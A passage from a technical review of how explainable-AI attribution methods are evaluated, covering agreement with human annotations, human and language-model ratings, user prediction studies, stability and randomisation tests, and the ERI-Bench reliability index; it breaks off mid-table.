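| Gradient × input | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |

Integrated Gradients overlapped most with the human marks but came last in the other two columns. The insertion test has the usual problems of removal tests because it starts from a blank image, but these results don't justify using overlap in its place.

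The two measures of agreement with people also conflict. On luggage X-rays, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was inside the marked box in 70% of images, but its average IoU was 0.12. On common objects, its IoU was 0.50, but the highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 22% of images. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM works better than the others on the two medical datasets, yet it had the lowest IoU of the six explainers on both.

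### A network that recognises wolves by snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a wolf classifier on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Their classifier shows why an explanation's overlap with a human annotation does not measure its faithfulness to the model. Suppose the wolf covers 30 of a photograph's 100 squares, snow covers the rest, and the network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95. Replacing the wolf with a husky leaves the probability at 0.95, but replacing the snow with grass lowers it to 0.10.

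If a network predicts "wolf" from snow in the background, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow. An annotator asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" outlines the animal, so the faithful heatmap has an IoU of 0 and also fails the pointing game. A heatmap that highlights exactly the animal has an IoU of 1, although the animal has no effect on the output. A developer who chose the explainer with the higher score would wrongly conclude that the network recognises wolves.

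Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that annotation benchmarks rest on the assumption that classifiers use the same features as people. Even medical data can violate this assumption. In the pancreas dataset in *Saliency-Bench*, the 281 scans with tumours come from one collection and the 80 healthy scans from another. A network could learn to tell the collections apart by differences in scanning or processing, and a faithful explanation would then highlight areas outside the tumour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining sources may have introduced such a bias.

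*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues instead that plausibility should come before other criteria, because heatmaps are meant for people. It compares heatmaps with records of where people looked in an image. But a heatmap copied from the gaze record would get a perfect score without using the network.

An explanation's overlap with human annotations can still be informative if someone first establishes what the model uses. If changing the animal in an image changes a network's output but changing the background doesn't, an explainer that highlights the background is probably wrong.

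### Heart recordings and tables

Expert annotations are much scarcer outside images. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026), two experts annotated 20 ECGs, half of them normal, without seeing the original diagnosis or the network's prediction. They marked the important segments on the standard twelve-lead recording and, separately, on CineECG, which shows the path of the heart's electrical impulse in three dimensions.

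The network classified ECGs as normal or abnormal with 83% accuracy on its test set. Dobiczek and colleagues explained its predictions on the twelve leads, added up the attribution scores at each time step and projected the totals onto the CineECG path. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the length marked by both the expert and the explanation, divided by the sum of the two marked lengths. Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.47 on the twelve leads and 0.56 on the path.

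These scores need a chance level for comparison. An explanation that marked every time step would get a Dice score of 0.46 if the experts had marked 30% of the steps. The study has no such control, and it used the cut-offs that gave the highest Dice score on the same 20 cases. LIME and KernelSHAP are rough controls because their scores had almost no rank correlation with the experts' marks, yet they got Dice scores of 0.42 on the leads and 0.46 on the path. Part of the improvement from 0.47 to 0.56 may therefore come from the experts' marks being easier to match on the path.

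On the path, overlap was higher when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the explanation can highlight the right place even when the network misclassifies the ECG. A network can indeed use the right part of the signal and still classify it wrongly. But the explanation may instead have missed whatever caused the error, and the overlap can't distinguish these two possibilities. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

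Annotating an ECG is harder than outlining a wolf in an image, partly because it takes a specialist and the evidence often has no clear edges. The protocol used windows of at least 25 or 50 milliseconds, depending on the part of the heartbeat, and widened single moments by 10 milliseconds on each side. An explainer that highlights one exact moment scores lower against such a window. Normal recordings are especially difficult because a cardiologist has to check the whole heartbeat to rule out a problem. The Dice score on the path was 0.53 for normal recordings and 0.59 for abnormal ones.

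People can't outline the important part of a table as they can with an object in an image. A loan officer can say that income matters, but not whether it added two or three points to one applicant's score, or which of two nearly identical income columns the model used. Researchers often compare the top features with published knowledge instead. Salih, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure*, reviewed 20 studies of early heart failure, most of which used measurements extracted from scans or ECGs. Ten didn't evaluate their explanations, seven compared them with the literature and three used indirect tests. Comparison with the literature has the same weakness as comparison with a person's outline of an object, because an explanation can score well by matching what people expect even if the model relies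 on something else.

### Ratings of explanations

Ratings are easier to collect than marks and work for any format. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people for *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. The annotators answered six questions, including whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. The first question is close to an annotation test, and a heatmap that highlights snow would probably score badly on it.

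Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings. For the first question, its predictions correlated at about 0.50 with the annotators' most common answer, compared with 0.84 for individual annotators. This comparison favours the annotators, since their own ratings helped determine that answer. The researchers also used the predicted ratings to guide RISE. When the ratings replaced the classifier's output entirely, the heatmaps highlighted some regions without justification and left out others. They warn that such an explainer ignores the model's true behaviour.

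They also report that choosing the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image did not reduce faithfulness. However, the average faithfulness correlation was close to zero both for the chosen explanations (0.063) and across all explainers (0.058), so there was little faithfulness to lose.

### XAI-Arena and language models as judges

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human raters with a language model, GPT-5.4, which rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. The averages below are for explanations presented as text.

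| Dimension | What the judge rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
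| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the reader trust the model the right amount | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps with the next step | 2.89 |

The data are synthetic tables with 20 to 100 features and real ones about breast tumours, telephone customers and Californian house prices. The explanations come from SHAP, LIME and three methods that don't score the features of a single prediction. One of these, DiCE, lists changes to the input that would change the prediction. GPT-5.4 judged each explanation in four roles, from machine-learning developer to non-technical user, which produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

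Forty-eight people rated SHAP and DiCE explanations for one telephone customer, for comparison with GPT-5.4's ratings. Four text explanations, each rated on eight dimensions, gave 32 pairs of average human and GPT-5.4 ratings. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 and differed by 0.87 points on average. GPT-5.4 tended to give higher ratings where people did, which supports using it as a rough proxy for human ratings.

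But the 32 pairs mix differences between explanations with differences between dimensions. If people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation about 6 for clarity and about 3 for transparency, the correlation would be high even if they disagreed about which explanation was better. Ranking explanations requires agreement within each dimension, which has only four pairs. The correlation within a dimension was 0.80 for faithfulness and −0.89 for actionability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory.

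Even if the faithfulness rating agreed perfectly with people, it would not measure faithfulness, because neither the people nor GPT-5.4 tested the model. In the earlier example with two income columns, an applicant with 2.0 in both would get an output of 2.0 from either f = x₁ or f = x₂. An explanation that attributes all of this output to x₂ is correct for the second model and wrong for the first, but the judge would receive the same text in both cases and have no basis for giving different ratings.

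The results suggest that GPT-5.4 relied on other clues. Its prompt names the explanation method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.2 points higher than LIME on average. Swapping the two names on the same scores would show how much of this comes from reputation. Adding a plot also raised the faithfulness ratings, although a plot doesn't make an explanation more accurate about the model.

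For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings correlated at −0.127 with a removal test. Removal tests have their own faults, so this alone doesn't prove the ratings wrong. The ratings correlated much more strongly with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75), but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect SHAP's higher scores on both.

Using several language models would not solve the problem, since they could all be biased towards rating SHAP as more faithful. Their ratings also don't always agree. For interpretability, the correlation was 0.673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but −0.015 between Claude and Mistral Small 4.

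### Predicting and correcting the model

The best argument for involving people is that an explanation fails its purpose if nobody can use it. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all of a network's parameters would be completely faithful but incomprehensible, so they measured whether explanations help people predict what a model will do.

Participants saw five images with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images. These had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can reveal the prediction without helping participants understand the model. Each participant did this three times with one type of explanation, or none. A control group saw heatmaps made without the model.

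The study covered three problems: a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, two families of leaves that lay people can't easily tell apart, and two species of fox that an ImageNet network often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Heatmaps during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
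| Made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

Grad-CAM helped most with wolves and huskies, where a useful heatmap has to highlight the background. Scoring that heatmap against an annotation of the animal would count this as an error. Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad was the only explainer with a significant benefit on both wolves and leaves. No explainer helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features it detects there. Knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which ear shape it associates with each kind of fox.

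Scores on a removal test were a poor guide to usefulness. On wolves and leaves, some of the least useful explainers had among the best removal scores. The test may have measured faithfulness badly, or people may have been unable to use faithful heatmaps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates these two steps, in which an explanation must reflect the model's reasoning and then improve people's understanding of the model. We can't tell from a failed task which step went wrong.

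Success at predicting a model's decisions can also be misleading. As with AXE, someone who wrongly believed that a bank used a near copy of the income column instead of the column itself would still predict almost all of its decisions. To expose the mistake, the task would have to include applicants whose values in the two columns differ enough to change the decision.

Other studies of heatmaps have had modest results. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that LRP heatmaps helped people notice particular features the network responded to, but hardly helped them predict its output on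 new images. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that other types of explanation usually did better than heatmaps.

Tasks are easier to adapt to tables than annotations are, because nobody has to decide in advance what the correct attribution is. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants working with a model of bicycle demand made their own predictions, answered questions about how the model used its features, and identified the ranges in which it made large errors. To predict better than the model, they had to recognise its systematic errors and allow for them. The correct answers to the feature questions came from the model's behaviour, so an explanation that only confirmed participants' existing beliefs about bicycle demand would not have been enough.

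## Testing whether explanations change when they should and stay fixed when they should

A radiologist who scans the same X-ray film twice gets two slightly different files, but she would expect the same explanation for both. If someone replaced the trained model with an untrained one, she would expect the explanation to change. Both expectations can be tested without knowing the correct explanation, by comparing the explainer's outputs with each other.

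### Average and worst-case change

Let E(x) be the attribution for input x, and let t be a small change that should not matter, such as faint noise. With d for the distance between two attributions, the drift over a family of such changes is

drift(x) = average over t of d(E(x), E(t(x))).

Worst-case sensitivity uses the maximum change in the explanation instead of the average. Yeh and colleagues proposed both measures in 2019, as max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, for noise of limited size. The related local Lipschitz estimate takes the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input.

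Suppose 99 of 100 small changes move an explanation by 0.01 and one moves it by 5. The average drift is only 0.06, which hides the large change. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends also reporting the maximum, since a single large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings.

The maximum is harder to measure. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, estimates it from random samples of noise, as most software does. If one change in 1,000 disrupts the explanation, ten samples will include such a change about 1% of the time, and 1,000 samples about 63% of the time. The reported maximum tends to grow with the number of samples, so studies that used different numbers of samples aren't directly comparable.

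What counts as a small change depends on the data. Adding 0.1 to a standardised age column makes an applicant slightly older, but adding 0.1 to a column that codes sex as 0 or 1 produces an impossible row. If a heartbeat starts 10 milliseconds later, a good explanation also shifts by 10 milliseconds, so a fair test compares the explanation of the shifted signal, E(t(x)), with a shifted copy of the original explanation, E(x).

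### Distances that disagree

The next table shows three explainers' scores for three features, before and after a small change. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each explainer's two lists of scores, and rank distance is 1 minus their Spearman correlation.

| Explainer | Before | After | Euclidean | Cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 2) | (8, 6, 4) | 5.39 | 0 | 0 |
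| B | (4.0, 3.9, 3.8) | (3.8, 3.9, 4.0) | 0.28 | 0.001 | 2 |
| C | (4, 3, 2) | (4, 1, 0.5) | 2.50 | 0.11 | 0 |

Explainer A is the least stable by Euclidean distance, C by cosine distance and B by rank distance. So for any two of these explainers, at least two of the distances disagree about which is more stable. Euclidean distance also depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing all of an explainer's scores by ten cuts its drift to a tenth.

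The same thing happens with real explainers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on three collections of medical images altered with lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. Some explainers kept highlighting the same area, while others were more consistent pixel by pixel. In one set of rankings from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Integrated Gradients comes first of 17 explainers on max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, but between 11th and 13th on four other stability metrics.

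### When a changed explanation is correct

A more basic problem with drift is that a small change to the input may change what the model does, and then the explanation should change too.

When an explainer's scores add up to the model's output, we can calculate the least they must change. If a change to the input raises the output of the additive four-column credit model by 2, the scores must add up to 2 more than before. The smallest adjustment adds 0.5 to each score, a Euclidean distance of 1. In general, if the output changes by Δ and there are D features, the distance is at least |Δ|/√D. But if the input change was a 2-point rise in the applicant's income, a faithful explainer adds all 2 to the income score, a distance of 2, and one with less drift would be wrong.

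Some of the drift in explanations that a benchmark records comes from the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived upper limits on how far removal-based scores can move, and made the scores steadier by making the model smoother. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that existing measures largely ignore differences in the model's output, and call for a metric that exposes weaknesses in the explainer instead of the network. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier attempt from 2022, a set of relative stability metrics that account for how much the input, the model's internal representation and its output changed.

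### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

A simpler remedy is to discard the cases in which the prediction changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compare two explanations only if the model's top class is the same for the original and the altered image. They call the share of images that pass this filter the retention rate.

The study tested four explainers on three convolutional networks and one transformer. It used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each image was changed in five ways: rotated by 15 degrees, shifted sideways by 20 pixels, brightened by 50%, given added noise, and strongly compressed as a JPEG. Three components measure stability.

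- Structural similarity compares the averages, variances and covariance of the two heatmaps within small windows.
- The rank score is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two maps. Unrelated maps get about 0.5.
- Top-100 overlap is the intersection over union of the 100 highest-scoring positions in each map, out of 150,528.

| Explainer | Structure, ImageNet | Rank, ImageNet | Top-100, ImageNet | Mean, ImageNet | Mean, CIFAR-10 | Mean, COCO |
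|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for every network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar seem to have read rescaled values as correlations when they describe the rank scores of Integrated Gradients as moderate. Their formula produces the means only if the rank column is already rescaled, and in that case 0.603 corresponds to a correlation of just 0.21.

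Grad-CAM's lead may owe a lot to its coarse heatmap, which has only 7 × 7 cells on most of these networks, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarseness absorbs small disturbances. It also helps with rotations and shifts, because their formulas compare the same position in both maps without first undoing the movement. Suppose an object moves 20 pixels to the right and two explainers follow it perfectly. A highlighted strip 10 pixels wide no longer overlaps its old position, while a strip 100 pixels wide shares 80 of the 120 pixels covered by its old and new positions, an overlap of 0.67.

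This also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Excluding LIME, average stability was 0.497 for rotations and shifts, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that benchmarks based only on noise overestimate stability. But even a perfect explainer would lose points under rotation in this test, because its heatmap would turn with the image.

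### What the filter leaves

Very few images passed the filter for three of the five changes.

| Change | Mean retention | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 34.5% | 0.0–94.4% |
| Rotation | 30.9% | 0.0–88.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0.0–11.7% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 0.0–9.0% |
| Shift | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |

Without the filter, a benchmark would mostly have compared explanations of different predictions. But Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that filtering leaves a comparison mainly between two kinds of change, rotation and noise.

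The retention rates are doubtful. A shift of 20 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide rarely hides the object, yet it changed nearly every prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar blame the black strip it leaves at the edge, but rotation also leaves black corners and preserved 31% of predictions. They give an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates in the table average only 40.8%. They put the smallest retained group at 553 pairs, but 0.6% of ImageNet's 40,000 images is 240. The scores for individual changes depend on these figures, though the principle of the filter doesn't.

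An unchanged label doesn't prove that the model reached it in the same way. The probability of "wolf", for example, could fall from 0.99 to 0.40 and still be the highest. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also limiting the change in confidence, but a model could produce even an identical output in a different way.

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two test results, max(x₁, x₂). For a patient with results (0.80, 0.79), the output is 0.80, and x₁ determines it. After a tiny change to (0.79, 0.80), the output is still 0.80, but now x₂ determines it. The gradient moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Shapley values with a zero baseline move from (0.405, 0.395) to (0.395, 0.405), a distance of 0.014. Both explainers are correct both times. The filter keeps this pair, so the benchmark ranks the gradient as far less stable, even though the gradient changed because the model's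 response to its inputs changed. Dividing the change in explanation by the change in output would not solve this, because the output does not change.

### Retraining and checkpoints

The model can also change while the input stays the same. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) describes explanations of language models as sensitive to this randomness.

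*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, July 2026) argues that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explainer. Elangovan and Ting compared two checkpoints (saved versions from a single training run) of each of three networks that sorted chest X-rays into five classes. At the first checkpoint, only the final layer had been trained on X-rays; by the second, training had adjusted all the layers. They used the 2,430 test images that every network classified correctly at both checkpoints.

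They explained each prediction with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, two methods based on Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient. The overlap below is the intersection over union of the highlighted areas at the two checkpoints, and the correlation compares the full heatmaps.

| | DenseNet201 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, overlap | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.519 |
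| Grad-CAM++, overlap | 0.690 | 0.643 | 0.383 |
| LayerCAM, correlation | 0.368 | 0.220 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++, correlation | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.506 |

By overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting emphasise this reversal. They discuss the correlations much less, but these show a larger reversal. For both explainers, ranking the three networks by correlation gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by overlap. Large highlighted areas could contribute to this, since two unrelated areas that each cover 87.5% of an image have an overlap of 0.78.

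The reversal between explainers is also fragile. Tuberculosis gets 53% of the weight in the averages, although it makes up only 4% of the test images. In an appendix, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is 0.019 instead of 0.078, apparently because every image counts equally there. The two leading networks rank in the same order of stability under LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ for four of the five classes, all except pneumonia. The size of some differences supports the position more strongly. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

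These numbers do not establish which explainer was right. InceptionV3's F1 score rose the most between the checkpoints, from 0.767 to 0.965, so the network probably changed how it used the images. LayerCAM's high overlap could then mean that it missed the change. Restricting the test to correctly classified images has the same weakness as the label filter, because a network can classify an image correctly at both checkpoints for different reasons.

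### Equally accurate models

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes that a robust explainer should give similar explanations for similar models. This is sensible if "similar" means that the models respond alike to changes in their inputs, but not if it only means that they are equally accurate.

The two income columns from the tabular example show why. For the applicant with incomes of 2.0 and 2.1, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give almost the same output, but their faithful attributions are 2.9 apart. The conditional Shapley values for the two models are only 0.07 apart, so they would score better on a test of stability across retraining.

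The models differ most where the data contain no examples. If we set x₂ to zero, the first model still outputs 2.0 and the second outputs 0. When two models differ by at most ε both on an input and on the version with one feature removed, their removal scores for that feature differ by at most 2ε. This bound is not guaranteed if the models agree only on real applicants.

Rawal and colleagues object to scoring explanations against one fixed correct answer per input because this rewards an explainer for giving the same explanation for every model in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well.

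A better test checks whether differences between explanations match differences in the models' behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes pairs of models whose explanations have different top features and checks whether the models also respond differently when those features change. In the income example, raising x₁ by 1 raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the different explanations are justified. If both models had responded identically, the difference between the explanations would have been an artefact of the explainer.

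### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues popularised the opposite test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), an explainer that returns the same map for the trained and the randomised model appears not to depend on the model's parameters. Guided Backprop did badly because it behaved much like an edge detector.

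If an explanation stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, that is strong evidence against the explainer. Partial similarity is harder to interpret, because a faithful explanation of the random network may resemble that of the trained one. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), gradient × input gives (3, 10). With random weights of −1 and 2 it gives (−1, 20), so x₂ still has the larger absolute score because its value is ten times as large. If both weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, x₂ has the larger absolute score 94% of the time. The scores are correct for all these models, but a test that compares rankings of absolute scores would usually show no change.

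Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original conclusions about networks may come from the tasks rather than the explainers. If an image contains a digit on an empty background, for example, explanations of very different models can all highlight the digit. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomising only the upper layers leaves the strongest signals from the lower layers largely in place, so a faithful explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps easily score well, because noise does not resemble the map produced before randomisation.

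Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in 2024. One averages explanations over slightly altered inputs before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy explainers. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, which avoids comparing two maps position by position.

### Explainers that pass without explaining

A constant explainer, such as one that highlights the centre of every image, has zero drift whatever the distance, the changes or the filter. It would get the maximum score of 1 in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, where Grad-CAM scores 0.722, and would also be perfectly stable across retraining. Randomising the model's weights reveals the problem, because the heatmap stays the same when it should change.

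The stability suite has a milder version of this problem. For COCO, each network had a new final layer with 80 outputs but was not trained on COCO, so its predicted classes seem to have been arbitrary. Grad-CAM still scored 0.671.

| Null explainer | Small input changes | Randomised weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same map every time | Passes | Fails |
| New random scores on every run | Fails | Passes |
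| One random map for each set of weights | Passes | Passes |

The first two rows show why a benchmark needs both tests. The third explainer uses the model's weights to seed a random number generator and returns the same map for every input. This map never drifts, and it changes completely when the weights change, but its scores are meaningless. A useful explainer must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough, so a benchmark must also check whether the scores match the model's behaviour.

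*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) applies seven metrics to eight widely used explainers and proposes stability as a stand-in for clinical relevance in medical imaging. Stability could track clinical relevance among established explainers, but the constant explainer shows that it would stop doing so once developers started optimising for stability.

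### Testing the stability metrics themselves

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested average sensitivity and max-sensitivity in two cases where they thought the right result was known. They published a journal article on the same subject, *Meta-evaluation of robustness metrics*, in 2026.

In the first case, a decision tree predicted a number from images of simple shapes on textured backgrounds. Its exact explanation is the set of pixels it checked on the way to its prediction, weighted by how much each check helped separate the training data. Both metrics were 0.000, as expected. However, even a perfect explanation can drift, because if noise pushes a pixel past one of the tree's thresholds, the tree takes another path and the explanation should change. The result suggests that the noise was too weak to do this.

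In the second case, both the explanations and the predictions were random numbers. The researchers expected a value of 1, for complete instability, but average sensitivity was 0.010 and max-sensitivity was 0.011. They concluded that considering only a narrow neighbourhood around each input makes the metrics unreliable.

The formula can't produce such small values from fresh noise. Two independent noise maps with a standard deviation of 1 differ by about 1.41 per pixel, so for 10,000 pixels the distance is about 141. The more likely cause is a difference in scale. Quantus, a widely used toolkit, by default divides the distance by the norm of the input image. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 255 and were typically around 130, the result would be about 1.41/130 = 0.011 at any resolution. This is unconfirmed, but it would mean that the metric detected the instability and the researchers had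 no suitable value to compare the result with.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a better result for max-sensitivity. When an explanation was made worse in steps, the metric ranked pairs of versions correctly 95.8% of the time, though a constant explanation would still score better than all of them.

Dividing drift by the average distance between explanations of unrelated inputs would give it a meaningful scale. An explainer that returns fresh noise would then score about 1, whatever the units or number of pixels. A constant explainer would produce 0/0, as would the one that draws a single random map for each set of weights, showing that neither responds to the input. An edge filter would still score well because its maps differ between images, so detecting it would still require randomising the weights.

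## ERI-Bench, a reliability test for three data types

Researchers usually run separate tests of whether explanations stay stable under noise, after retraining or over time. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) combined such tests into one family of scores, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), and a benchmark, ERI-Bench, meant to cover images, time series and tables. They present ERI as a supplement to faithfulness tests. The paper dates from February 2026 and seems not to have been revised since.

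### Five scores from one formula

Every version of the index converts drift into a score between 0 and 1:

ERI = 1 / (1 + drift).

An explanation that never changes scores 1, one with a drift of 1 scores 0.5, and one with a drift of 9 scores 0.1. Each version of the score measures drift under a different kind of change.

| Version | What changes | How drift is measured |
|---|---|---|
| ERI-S | Random noise is added to the input | Average distance between the explanations before and after |
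| ERI-R | One feature becomes a near copy of another | Distance between the explanation without the copy's score and the explanation after merging the two features |
| ERI-M | The model moves to its next checkpoint, or someone retrains it with another random seed | Average distance between the explanations from successive models |
| ERI-D | The data shift, for example from one season to the next | Distance between the average explanations for the two sets of data |
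| ERI-T | Time moves on by one step | Average distance between consecutive explanations |

For ERI-R, the copy of feature xᵢ is xⱼ = αxᵢ + √(1 − α²) Z, where Z is independent noise and α ranges from a chosen starting value to 1, at which point the two features are identical.

The 1 in the denominator makes the score depend on units. Suppose noise moves the explanation of an electricity forecast by 50 megawatts. The ERI is 1/51 = 0.02 in megawatts and 1/1.05 = 0.95 in gigawatts. Sengupta and colleagues write that the benchmark uses normalised cosine distances to prevent this, but they report a drift of 3.87 in one experiment, which is above the maximum cosine distance of 2. They found that the ranking of explainers hardly changed between Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance (rank correlations of at least 0.92).

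ERI-D compares only averages. If half of the explanations rise by 3 and the other half fall by 3, the average stays the same and ERI-D is 1. It can also penalise a correct explainer for a change that should happen, such as temperature counting for more in a forecast when the data shift towards winter. The paper defines ERI-D but reports no results for it.

Sengupta and colleagues recommend averaging the other four scores to get a single number, and also reporting the lowest score, since an average can hide a severe failure.

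### Data, models and explainers

The benchmark uses four datasets. The first contains EEG microstates, which are patterns of electrical activity in the brain that last tens of milliseconds. UCI HAR contains smartphone motion data from people walking, sitting or standing. A Norwegian dataset records the hourly electricity load in five zones over several years, and CIFAR-10 provides the images. The models are small networks with two layers of 128 units for EEG and HAR, a two-layer LSTM for electricity and a ResNet-18 for images.

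The explainers include Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, both with a zero baseline, and DeepSHAP with 100 background rows. Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time and measures how much the model's error grows. Mutual information (MI) and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measure how strongly a feature and the output are statistically related. MCIR is the researchers' own method, and random scores serve as a control. The researchers left SAGE, a Shapley method for whole models, out of the main comparison because it required too much computation.

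The ERI-Bench experiments used 10 random seeds and 500 noise samples. According to the paper, 500 samples determine the score for a single input to within 0.06 with 95% confidence, provided the distances lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over many inputs narrows this margin, but the main table has no error bars, so differences such as 0.9968 versus 0.9976 are hard to interpret.

The test also adds a lot of time to fast explainers, because 500 noisy inputs need 500 extra explanations. In the one case with measured times, explaining and scoring took 268 times as long as explaining alone. The text nevertheless gives an overhead of 10–15% for Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

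### A table of drifts that are mostly scores

The main results, rounded here, appear under the heading "drift", so lower values should be better. Each cell lists the values for noise / redundancy / time / model updates.

| Explainer | EEG | HAR | Norwegian load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 / 0.971 / 0.024 / 0.682 | 0.997 / 0.996 / 0.003 / 0.323 | 0.998 / 0.999 / 0.949 / 0.931 |
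| SHAP | 0.949 / 0.914 / 0.012 / 0.841 | 0.755 / 0.765 / 0.011 / −0.289 | 0.977 / 0.977 / 0.875 / 0.559 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 / 0.972 / 0.026 / 0.968 | 0.994 / 0.997 / 0.014 / 0.782 | 0.997 / 0.999 / 0.948 / 0.925 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996 / 0.967 / 0.475 / 0.832 | 0.995 / 0.998 / 0.418 / 0.833 | 0.997 / 0.999 / 0.937 / 0.930 |
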